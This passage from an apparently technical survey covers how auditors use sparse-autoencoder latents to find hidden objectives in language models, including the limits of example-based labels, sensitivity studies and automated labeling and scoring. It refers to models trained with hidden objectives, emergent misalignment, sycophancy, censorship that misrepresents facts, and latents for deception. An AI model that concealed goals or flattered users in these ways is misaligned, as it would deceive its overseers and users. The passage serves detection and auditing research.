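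That is reassuring about the dictionary as a whole, but less so for an audit. If a latent's activation reaches 60 on its top examples but only 4 in the target model's answers, the top examples may show a use of the latent unrelated to those answers. Passages where it also fires at about 4 are the ones worth reading. With the landmark latents, for example, an auditor who sees the bridge latent firing weakly might conclude that the model is representing the Golden Gate when it is describing Alcatraz.

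Even the texts that activate a latent most may show only the setting in which it fires. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) looked for the latents that contributed most to two kinds of bad behaviour: general misalignment after training on false health information, and inappropriate agreement with users' beliefs. The same latent ranked first for both. GPT-5 read its top web passages and described them as long-form political argument about policy and governance, which would have given an auditor investigating flattery little reason to examine the latent further. However, the tokens it promotes include "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "utterly", and steering with it made the model aggressive and inflammatory. The top passages were political because such language is common in political argument on the web.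 Dupre la Tour and Mossing called the latent "provocative". It raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%, more than any other latent they tested.

Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the latents they examined are better explained by what the model is about to write than by the text before the firing token. One such latent fires when the next word is likely to relate to applications. The passages that activate a latent like this may have no visible theme, and the list of tokens it promotes is then more useful than the passages.

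### The warning from BERT

A corpus can also mislead by what it leaves out. Researchers ran into this before anyone applied SAEs to language models. BERT is an early language model from Google that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, treated each of these numbers as a neuron and looked for the sentences that activated it most. They did this separately for several corpora. For neuron 221, the results had nothing in common:

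| Corpus | Strongest sentences for neuron 221 |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about what a particular song means |
| Passages from Wikipedia | Events that the sentence introduces with an exact date |
| Novels | People taking objects out of a bag or pocket |

Each corpus alone would have given a confident answer. Across four corpora, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

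Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions, which there is no reason to expect the model to use. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how they had been picked. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and only 14% of the sets of random sentences. A consistent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a direction to represent anything. The researchers' main explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each corpus also occupies its own region of the space, so the top sentences for the same direction come from a different cluster in each.

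A corpus may also contain only a neuron's weaker activations. When the researchers compared the ten strongest activations from one corpus with those from another, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, all ten from one corpus were weaker than all ten from the other. Someone who had only the weaker corpus would have been reading the neuron's middle range without knowing it.

Later work has weakened the warning but not removed it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the conflicting patterns to single neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which is the problem SAEs aim to solve. When Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 random latents and 50 random neurons from Sonnet, the neurons were much harder to interpret. A mixed corpus also helps. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew its examples from the Pile and argued that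 a pattern found across several of its subsets means more than a pattern found in only one, but acknowledged that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

In an audit, that one kind of text may well be text in which the target model shows the behaviour under investigation. On ordinary text, latent 30277 looks like a latent for technical and scientific writing, and its connection to the hidden objective is visible only in conversations with the reward-model-bias target. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on more than one dataset. For an auditor, one of those datasets should consist of the target model's own answers.

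### Whether a latent fires on new texts like its examples

A latent's page shows texts on which it fired, but not similar texts on which it didn't. A latent whose examples are all harmful requests may still fail to fire on half of harmful requests. Tian and colleagues define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to its examples. Templeton and colleagues had left sensitivity largely unmeasured because it is hard to produce new texts about a concept without bias.

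Tian and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, produce them. For each latent, they gave it the 15 example passages with the firing tokens marked and asked for new passages that kept whatever the examples had in common and varied in the same ways. They then ran ten new passages through the target model and its SAE and counted how many made the latent fire:

$$\text{sensitivity}_i = \frac{\text{new passages on which latent } i \text{ fires}}{10}$$

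The writing model received no label for the latent. If a latent doesn't activate on text written from a label, the label may be at fault. In early trials, adding automated labels made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general.

The main test used a dictionary of a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 latents and kept the 2,061 that fired often enough and still fired on examples trimmed to short snippets. Most of these had high sensitivity, and 1,347 of them also scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of interpretability. Of those 1,347, 82 (6%) fired on half of the new passages or fewer, including 23 (2%) that fired on a fifth or fewer. Parkhamchuk and Payne cite the study for the claim that most interpretable latents have poor sensitivity, which greatly overstates the result.

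To check whether the new passages were poor imitations, human annotators rated 102 texts against a latent's examples without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the latent "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. Only one of the 62 failures seemed unrelated. They rated all 16 control passages, which were written for a different latent, as weakly related or unrelated. The new passages shared runs of five or more tokens with the examples slightly less often than the examples did with one another, so they weren't copies. A few of the failures may still be artefacts, because latents fired less reliably when the relevant word came very early in a passage.

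Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. The decline appeared in all seven SAE designs that Tian and colleagues tested, and in the Gemma dictionaries it remained after they adjusted for how often latents fire. One known cause is absorption, in which a general latent such as "math" stops firing on texts where a more specific one such as "algebra" does. An auditor who chooses a large dictionary because it is more likely to contain a rare concept therefore gets latents that fire less reliably.

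If an auditor searches for a latent with a sensitivity of 0.5 by trying five suitable prompts, there is a 3% chance that the latent activates on none of them. At a sensitivity of 0.2, the chance is 33%. The real risk may be higher, because these figures treat the prompts as independent, and a latent that fails to activate on one kind of phrasing will probably fail on it every time.

The study also excluded many of the latents that auditors care about most. A latent had to supply 15 examples from 2 million tokens, which rules out rare concepts. It also had to fire on at least 90% of its examples after they were trimmed, which rules out latents that need a longer context, as the toxic persona latent may. The trimming filter alone removed 51% of latents in the smallest Gemma dictionaries and 79% in the largest. In a separate collection of 112 dictionaries, average sensitivity was 0.83 before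 this filter and 0.98 after it. Some of the excluded latents probably failed only because their examples were trimmed, but the 6% figure still describes an easy group.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used small Top-k dictionaries for GPT-2 to measure sensitivity, meaning whether a latent that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. Latents that fired on at least half of all inputs almost always did, but those that fired on between 0.5% and 5% often did not. When $k$, the number of latents that the dictionary allowed to be active at once, rose from 32 to 128, the average sensitivity of these rarer latents fell from 0.65 to 0.50, although the dictionary reconstructed the model's activations more accurately. Changing the dictionary's width had almost no effect on sensitivity.

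A trivial change in wording can deactivate a latent just above the top-$k$ cutoff. Active latents closest to the cutoff became inactive in 94% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. An auditor who finds a suspicious latent just above the cutoff should therefore rephrase the prompt before drawing conclusions from the latent's presence or, later, its absence.

The two studies disagree on the details. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell with dictionary width and rose with the number of active latents. The difference may arise because they had filtered out the most fragile latents, and because Huang and colleagues tested no dictionary wider than 12,288 latents. The studies don't settle which dictionary an auditor should choose, but both show that a latent's failure to activate is poor evidence that a concept is absent.

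### Censored models and the search-tool objection

If the corpus contains a document that describes a model's hidden behaviour, a latent's top examples may include it. The auditor would then learn about the behaviour from the document, which an ordinary text search might have found just as well. Latent 30277 raises this concern because it fires on mentions of the invented Oxford study. If the example corpus included the target model's training documents, the latent's page could show the list of biases.

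Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, designed an SAE experiment to rule this out. They studied Qwen3 models, which their Chinese developer trained to avoid or misrepresent politically sensitive subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models sometimes answer truthfully, which shows that they have the knowledge and makes them a more natural test than models with planted secrets. They had GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions, selected 100 that one of the Qwen3 models answered especially inaccurately, and used 90 of these as the test. They also collected more than 1,500 true facts that a full set of answers would include.

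The auditors trained a dictionary of 65,000 latents on the middle layer, using general web text and some chats, without adding any text about the censored subjects. They explained the latents using 10 million tokens from the Pile, from which they removed every passage containing keywords related to those subjects. For each question, they read the latents' activations on the control tokens of the assistant's turn and on an opening phrase they had written into the model's reply. They ranked the latents with a variant of the TF-IDF-style score and examined every one that scored above zero.

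A few of these latents seemed to add information. A question about how Falun Gong practitioners outside China organise protests and awareness campaigns activated a latent for distributing leaflets, which practitioners often do. A question about symbols used to remember 4 June 1989 activated two latents related to protest. But most latents were closely tied to the words on which they fired. Casademunt and colleagues found no evidence that SAEs are an effective way to extract the censored facts and left SAEs out of their main comparison. Simpler methods did far better. Fine-tuning the smaller model on unrelated examples of honesty raised the share of facts it revealed over ten answers from 26% to 73%.

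The result counts less against latents than it first appears to. The opening phrase restated the question ("The role that Hong Kong played in supporting activists after 1989"), so many of the tokens that the researchers read were the question's own words, and the latents there unsurprisingly reflected them. The keyword filter also has a drawback. With every passage about Tiananmen removed, the strongest remaining texts for a Tiananmen latent might be about other protests, which would make it look like a general latent for protest. The filter keeps the corpus from revealing the answer, but it also recreates the gap in coverage that misled the BERT researchers.

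The censored facts were also a hard target for any method that examines one latent at a time. A latent can represent leaflets or house arrest, but a fact includes who did what to whom. Even from a perfect latent for house arrest, an auditor couldn't learn that the authorities confined the wife of the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Latents are better suited to finding hidden words and habits of behaviour. In Cywiński and colleagues' secret-word experiments, any ordinary text about smiling is enough to identify the "smile" latent, and no document has to mention that the model is hiding the word. Similarly, the toxic persona latent's examples came from public web text and chats that didn't mention GPT-4o's fine-tuning, yet they led to a correct account of how the model had changed.

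There is also a case for accepting the description and deliberately using latents as a search tool. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model doesn't know what text to search for, but can use a latent that is active during the bad behaviour as the query. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used latents that control emergent misalignment in four open models to search a million web documents from a pre-training corpus. The searches returned recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Someone who knew only that the models' training had included bad advice would be unlikely to search for villain stories.

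How much the objection matters therefore depends on which texts the auditor has access to. A developer that holds the training data can search it directly, and should check whether the latents find anything that a plain text search of the same data would miss. An outside auditor of an open model usually has no incriminating documents to search, so latents are useful only if the auditor can understand them from ordinary text.

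## How language models write and score labels for latents

Large dictionaries have too many latents for anyone to read every latent's page, so they often come with labels, which a language model writes from the passages that activate each latent. An auditor looking at a list of active latents usually sees the labels first and may never open the pages. A wrong label can therefore cause the auditor to miss a relevant latent, so researchers also score labels automatically.

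### From passages to a label

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) describes the cheap open-source pipeline that a lot of later work builds on. The researchers collected activations over 10 million tokens of web text. For each latent, they sampled 40 passages of 32 tokens, put markers around the tokens where it fired, and listed the strength of each activation underneath.

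They then gave the passages to an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B. The prompt describes the model as "a meticulous AI researcher conducting an important investigation" and includes the instruction "Keep your interpretations short and concise." In one of the prompt's worked examples, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the label is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." The prompt also forbids lists of possible interpretations, so a latent with two unrelated meanings still gets a single label.

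The label depends on which passages the explainer is given. For one latent, the strongest passages alone led the explainer to describe a buffer, something that separates or protects. With passages from the whole range of activations, its label also covered "buff" and "Buffy", and the label's accuracy on new passages rose from 74% to 93%. For another latent, the wider sample led to a vague label about prepositions and articles that was right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the strongest passages led to a label about food and leftovers that was right 89% of the time. Across more than 500 latents, wider samples gave better scores on average.

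Some latents fire on too few passages to be labeled. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15% never fired in the 10 million tokens. When Paulo and colleagues switched to a corpus closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1% never fired. They also expected passages of 32 tokens to be too short for latents that track something over a long stretch of text.

The pipeline's main advantage is its low cost. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Most of the saving came from cheaper scoring. Writing the labels alone costs about $200 per million latents with Llama, according to Paulo and colleagues. At that price, labeling all 33.6 million latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary would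 cost less than $7,000.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

A label can read well and still be wrong, so researchers test it. They give a scorer model the label and some new passages, then compare the activations it predicts with the latent's real activations.

The oldest of the common methods is simulation, which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2023 to test descriptions of neurons. The scorer predicts how strongly the latent will fire on every token. If $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ is the prediction, and bars denote averages, the score is the correlation between the two:

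$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Detection is an easier task because the scorer only has to identify which passages in a mixed set activate the latent, without finding the token responsible.

Fuzzing tests whether a label identifies the tokens on which a latent fires. Every passage has marked tokens, but in some passages the latent doesn't fire on them. The scorer has to pick out the passages that are marked correctly.

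Detection and fuzzing both produce yes-or-no answers, which fall into four groups. For detection, a true positive ($TP$) is an activating passage that the scorer accepts, and a false negative ($FN$) is one that it rejects. A false positive ($FP$) is a non-activating passage that it accepts, and a true negative ($TN$) is one that it rejects. Three measures follow:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

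$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP + FN} + \frac{TN}{TN + FP}\right)$$

A label that is too narrow lowers recall, and one that is too broad lowers precision. Balanced accuracy corrects for unequal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. EleutherAI tested detection on 50 activating and 20 non-activating passages per latent, so a scorer that marked every passage as activating would be right 71% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing.

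Paulo and colleagues estimated what each method costs for 100,000 latents, with 100 passages per latent:

| Scoring method | With Llama 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The faster form of simulation requires probabilities that providers of closed models often withhold. Even with detection, scoring a label this thoroughly costs about 30 times as much as writing it.

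Fuzzing and detection are cheaper than simulation and lose little accuracy. When people rated how well 81 labels fitted their passages, their ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. The methods also reveal different faults. One label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer recognised the right verbs once they were marked, but the label was too vague about which sentences they had to appear in.

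The median label in the study scored about 0.75 on both fuzzing and detection. Randomly assigned labels scored 0.51, so the median label was about halfway between chance and a perfect score.

### Why random texts make vague labels look good

EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Suppose a detection test uses 20 non-activating passages and 50 activating ones, 35 with "don't" and 15 with "won't". If the non-activating passages are random web text, probably none contains "stop", but if they are near-misses, such as sentences about a bus stop, all of them do.

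| Label | Recall | Balanced accuracy, random texts | Balanced accuracy, near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the word 'stop'" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "'stop' after 'don't'" | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The broad label gets a perfect score with random texts, higher than the narrow label's score. But it does no better than guessing with near-misses, and its precision falls from 1.00 to 0.71.

The problem is worse for rare latents. Paulo and colleagues note that most latents are active on less than 0.1% of their corpus, so random non-activating passages are very diverse and hardly ever resemble the activating ones. A good score is also less meaningful in ordinary text when the latent is rare. Suppose a scorer accepts 90% of activating passages and wrongly accepts 5% of the rest, for a balanced accuracy of 0.925. If the latent fires in one passage in 1,000, fewer than 2% of the passages the scorer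 accepts will activate it.

Auditors can find near-misses by looking up latents whose directions are similar to the target latent's and taking passages that activate them but not the target. Large dictionaries split concepts finely, so these neighbours often represent closely related concepts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 50 such passages per latent alongside 50 random ones. It also has two language models write labels and test only each other's. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) chooses sentences similar to the activating ones and reports that these disprove wrong labels more effectively.

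In another test, often called generation scoring, a language model writes new texts that match the label, and the score is how many of them activate the latent. For a significant fraction of the 300 labels EleutherAI tested this way, none of the sentences activated the latent. The test is good at exposing labels that are too broad but can miss ones that are too narrow. For example, if a latent activates on "stop" after either "don't" or "won't", every sentence written from the label "'stop' after 'don't'" would activate it, even though the label leaves out "won't".

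A high average score isn't good evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), baseline dictionaries with random components scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for trained ones. Paulo and colleagues found a much larger gap, with median fuzzing scores of 0.55 for an untrained dictionary and about 0.76 for trained ones. The gap in the sanity checks was probably smaller because those baselines still learned the components that weren't random.

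Low scores can also be misleading. Tian and colleagues found latents that scored 0.6 or less on the automated test yet fired on at least 80% of new passages resembling their examples, and most of these latents looked interpretable. An auditor who filters out every latent with a low-scoring label would miss them.

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used latents to tell AI-written text from human writing. In one version, they kept only latents whose labels scored above 0.7. With standard dictionaries, the unfiltered detector ranked a random AI-written text above a random human one 94% of the time on an unfamiliar test set, compared with 88% for the filtered detector, so some of the discarded latents had evidently been useful. When the researchers first trained the dictionaries further on the kind of text they wanted to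 classify, filtering lowered the figure by less than one percentage point.

### Better explainer models

In 2024, Paulo and colleagues found that changing the explainer made little difference. Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly higher than those from Llama 3.1 70B, and both scored similarly to labels written by a person. Asking the explainer to reason step by step didn't help much either.

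Newer models do better on a stricter test, which measures how often sentences written from a label strongly activate the latent. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared Neuronpedia's default labels, written by GPT-4o mini, with labels written by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also trained their own explainer. The table gives the percentage of sentences that strongly activated the latent, averaged over two layers per model.

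| Target model | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 24 | 44 | 45 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 | 51 | 53 | 55 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27 | 27 | 32 | 40 |

A newer model could therefore give an auditor much more accurate labels than the old defaults. The default labels are also more alike. They scored 15.9% on a measure of how often latents with very different directions receive similar labels, compared with 6.7% for Claude's labels and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's.

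SAEExplainer is a copy of the target model's chat version that labels a latent from its direction, without reading passages. He, Zhao and colleagues insert the direction into the copy's activations at a placeholder word in the prompt. They first trained the explainer to reproduce Neuronpedia's labels. It then wrote several labels for each new latent, another model wrote texts from each label, and the researchers measured how strongly the texts activated the latent. They trained the explainer to prefer the label whose texts activated the latent most strongly over a weaker one, then repeated the process.

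The explainer first labeled one latent "references to naval ships and their specifications", but no text written from that label activated the latent. After two rounds of revision, the label mentioned the building, commissioning, cancellation and fate of Royal Navy ships, and every text written from it activated the latent.

This training rewards almost exactly what the table measures. On a looser test, which checks only whether sentences written from a label activate the latent more than neutral sentences do, the best competing label came within half a point or scored higher in three of six settings. The reward also doesn't measure recall, so it could favour labels that describe only the inputs that activate a latent most strongly.

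*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) also writes labels directly from a latent's direction. Its filter for reference labels discourages vague descriptions such as "things", "terms" or "important words".

### Labels based on outputs and weights

All the scores so far concern when a latent fires, but an auditor usually wants to know what the latent makes the model do. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways to base labels on a latent's effects.

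One method gives the explainer the 50 tokens that the latent promotes most and the 50 that it suppresses most, the same kind of list that appears on a latent's page. The other runs the model on 32 short random prompts while holding the latent at a high value, then gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most. This second method takes more computation but includes the effects of later layers.

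To test the labels, the researchers steered the model with the latent and then with two random latents. A judge model read the three sets of outputs and picked the one that matched the label. Output-based labels did better than passage-based labels on this test but worse at predicting when the latent fires. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence did best overall, improving on the best single method by 6% to 10% for Gemma 2.

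For example, one of their latents activates on passages about competition in business and finance, and promotes tokens about war. Together, the passages and tokens suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would reveal alone. The "provocative" latent from the previous section is similar, with political passages and angry output tokens.

EleutherAI found a latent that fired on a mixture of function words and punctuation. The explainer couldn't describe the latent from these tokens until it was shown that the latent promotes "she", "her" and "herself". Detection can't score the label fairly, because the scorer would have to infer from each passage whether the model was about to write a pronoun.

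Paulo and colleagues therefore added intervention scoring, which measures how much more probable the scorer finds the label $z$ after reading text from the steered model than after reading the model's ordinary text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\right]$$

The comparison requires equal steering strength, because a model steered very strongly may repeat a single word, which is easy to describe. Latents with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, so intervention scoring can identify some latents that the other methods miss.

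Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, interpret latents from weights alone, without a corpus or an explainer. They score output tokens by how strongly the latent promotes them. They also compute an input score for each token $v$, $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_v$, where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the latent's encoder weights and $\mathbf{e}_v$ is the model's input embedding of the token. A high input score means the token tends to activate the latent. Because the method uses no documents, it can't find a hidden behaviour through a text that happens to describe it.

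A token list is useful only if its tokens are related. Liu and Deng call a latent "semantic" if its top tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors and if its scores concentrate on a few tokens. By this standard, about 24% of the latents for Gemma 2 2B and 26% of those for Gemma 2 9B have coherent output tokens. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs, which the researchers set at the median for one layer of each model. The pattern across layers is more robust. In Gemma, coherent lists are common in early and late layers and rarer in between. In Llama 3.1 8B, input lists are coherent in early layers and output lists in late ones, but about a third of the way through the model, fewer than 1% of latents have a coherent list of either kind. Token lists are therefore least useful in the middle layers, which auditors often read.

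Coherent lists reflect what the latent does. Liu and Deng switched off semantic latents and measured the change in the score of each latent's top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for similar latents without coherent lists.

Other latents affect attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. In each attention head, a later token's query vector is compared with an earlier token's key vector, and a close match makes the model draw more from the earlier token. From the weights, Liu and Deng computed how latent $i$ affects the query and latent $j$ the key in the next layer:

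$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Here $\mathbf{q}_i$ and $\mathbf{k}_j$ are the two latents' contributions, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of dimensions in these vectors. Some latents direct more than 95% of a head's attention to ten others. In each test, switching off such a latent changed the head's attention at least 43 times as much, at the median, as switching off a comparison latent. A label written from passages would describe where such a latent fires but miss its role in moving information.

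### SAGE: testing rival explanations

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lets the explainer run experiments to test its labels, whereas a one-shot explainer gets no feedback on whether its label is right. The system uses GPT-5 in several roles. It starts with the ten passages that activate a latent most strongly and uses them to write rival explanations, including at least one prediction about what should not activate the latent.

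For each explanation, SAGE writes a new text that should activate the latent if the explanation is right. It runs the text through the target model, reads the latent's activation and chooses among four responses:

- If the latent fires strongly, as predicted, SAGE accepts the explanation.
- If the explanation keeps failing, SAGE rejects it.
- If the result fits only partly, SAGE refines the explanation and tests the new version.
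- If the result contradicts the prediction, SAGE keeps the explanation for the time being and tries a different text to find out why. Han and colleagues call this "refute".

A reviewer then checks whether each explanation has enough evidence and can ask for more tests, up to three times. The final description combines the accepted explanations, so a latent that responds to two unrelated things can have both in its label.

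The one-shot label for a latent in Qwen3-4B was negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't". A latent in Gemma 2 2B fired on the locks that coordinate parallel tasks in Python, C++ and Java code, but stayed inactive when SAGE tried a sentence about a door lock. SAGE writes these near-miss tests, which random texts fail to provide, for each latent as it goes.

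Han and colleagues compared SAGE with one-shot labels in Neuronpedia's style. GPT-5 wrote both, so the gains come from SAGE's testing rather than a better model. The table shows, first for one-shot labels and then for SAGE, the share of sentences written from each description that activated the latent to at least half its highest known level.

| Layer | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
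| 3 | 0.26 → 0.59 | 0.22 → 0.54 | 0.75 → 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.57 → 0.77 | 0.25 → 0.54 | 0.30 → 0.80 |
| 11 | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.12 → 0.23 | 0.36 → 0.56 |
| 23 | 0.12 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.28 | 0.28 → 0.56 |

On average, the share rose from 0.30 to 0.59. The simulation score rose much less, from 0.64 to 0.71. SAGE keeps explanations whose test texts activate the latent, so a large gain on a similar test is unsurprising. The simulation result probably better reflects how much more of the latent's behaviour the descriptions capture. The sample is also small, with ten latents per layer. Even with SAGE, fewer than a third of the sentences activated the latent in the two deeper Qwen layers.

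SAGE also uses far more tokens than one-shot labeling. With ten starting explanations, it used about 26,500 tokens per turn, and it can take many turns, while EleutherAI's one-shot explainer used about 1,000 tokens for a whole label. Using fifteen starting explanations raised SAGE's token use by 19% but its simulation score only from 0.664 to 0.667. A single turn for each of a million latents would take 26.5 billion tokens, but for a shortlist of 150 it would take about 4 million, so an auditor could use one-shot labels to draw up the shortlist and SAGE to check it. A few rounds may be enough. A similar agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) improved on one-shot labels for 64% to 83% of latents, mostly in the first round or two.

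The descriptions still depend on the passages that SAGE starts with. If those were all technical, as they probably would be for latent 30277, the agent could accept a precise description that never mentioned the hidden objective.

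## Searching for latents by description

With a labeled dictionary, an auditor can also start with a concept and search for the latents that represent it. An auditor who suspects that a model flatters its users can type "flattery" and get a list of latents before running any conversations. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, calls this the concept-to-feature task, the reverse of labeling. The auditor can compare the description with the labels, or write texts that contain the concept and see which latents they activate. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) makes the same distinction between automatic interpretation methods, which rely on labels, and contrastive methods, which rely on examples.

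### Matching a description to labels

The simplest method is to search the labels for a word. This works well for names and technical terms, which have few synonyms. But searching for "flattery" won't find Sonnet's latent for "sycophantic praise", and searching for "deception" won't find the one for biding time and hiding strength. A keyword search also can't separate the meanings of a word like "interest", which could refer to loans, hobbies or attention.

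An embedding model handles synonyms better. It turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The search program embeds all the labels in advance, then embeds each query and ranks the labels by their cosine similarity to it.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, built a tool for searching latents by description in Gemma 2 2B, with a dictionary of 16,384 latents for each of the model's 26 layers. Auditors often don't know which layer to search, so the tool ranks the layers. It finds the 10, 100 and 1,000 labels closest to the query across all layers, ranks the layers by how many labels each one contributes to each set, then averages each layer's three ranks. GPT-4o suggests clearer wording for vague queries.

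In one example, a user typed "plant" and accepted the suggestion "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture". The search led to latent 983 in layer 4, labeled "references to plants and plant-related topics". The tool compares how strongly each passage activates a latent with how similar the passage is to the label. One passage, about a factory, activated the latent strongly but had little similarity to the label. The latent evidently responds to the word "plant" as well as to vegetation, which the user confirmed by typing in new sentences.

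Twelve students who tried the tool gave it average ratings of 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5. One task was to find the latent most relevant to "negative emotions", but Li and colleagues don't report how many students succeeded, so the ratings are weak evidence that the search works.

Queries with two parts are harder. *D-Scope* (2026), which searches the latents of an image generator, gives the example of "red dress". The closest matches may be latents for red things in general or for dresses of any colour. The remedy is to subtract the embedding of a reference query, here "dress", and rescale the result to length one:

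$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{\mathbf{t}(\text{red dress}) - \mathbf{t}(\text{dress})}{\lVert \mathbf{t}(\text{red dress}) - \mathbf{t}(\text{dress}) \rVert}$$

Here $\mathbf{t}$ is the embedding of a query. An auditor searching for "lying about its goals" could similarly subtract the embedding of "talking about its goals" to avoid a list full of latents for goals.

A language model can also read the labels and follow instructions that an embedding can't capture well, such as a request for latents about the model flattering the user but not the user flattering the model. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a language model a full catalogue of one-sentence descriptions and asks for the $k$ latents most closely related to each target latent. This is practical only for a short catalogue, because a million labels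 at 15 tokens each would take 15 million tokens per query.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, combined the two methods, using embeddings to find candidate latents and a language model to rerank them. Results were slightly worse without reranking.

The catalogue prompt requires exactly $k$ matches, so the language model has to name $k$ latents even if none fits. Embedding search has the same problem, because some label is always the closest to the query. Of the three methods, only keyword search readily returns no results, so an auditor shouldn't take a list of results as evidence that the dictionary contains the concept.

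None of these methods can find a latent that has no label. Jiang and colleagues used a dictionary of 65,536 latents for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B and found labels for only 61,521 of them. They suggest this may be because Goodfire, the company that released the dictionary, had removed "a significant portion of harmful features". If so, the 4,015 unlabeled latents could include many that an auditor would want to find.

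### Searching by example

Templeton and colleagues searched for safety-relevant latents among the millions in Sonnet's dictionaries mainly by writing prompts. Sometimes they ran a single prompt about a concept and looked at the latents that fired most strongly on particular tokens. The labels still helped them see at a glance what each latent might represent.

The most active latents often reflected punctuation, syntax or individual words instead of the concept. The researchers therefore used sets of prompts and kept only latents that were active on all of them. They often added contrasting prompts and removed any latent that was active on those too. They sometimes had Claude write the prompts, such as a varied set about AIs pretending to be good. To find a latent for unsafe code, they trained a linear classifier on the latents' activity in secure and vulnerable programs.

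An auditor who requires a latent to fire on every prompt can discard relevant latents. If a latent fires on 90% of suitable texts, and the prompts are independent, it has a 59% chance of firing on all of five prompts and a 35% chance on all of ten. Requiring it to fire on most of the prompts instead will discard fewer relevant latents.

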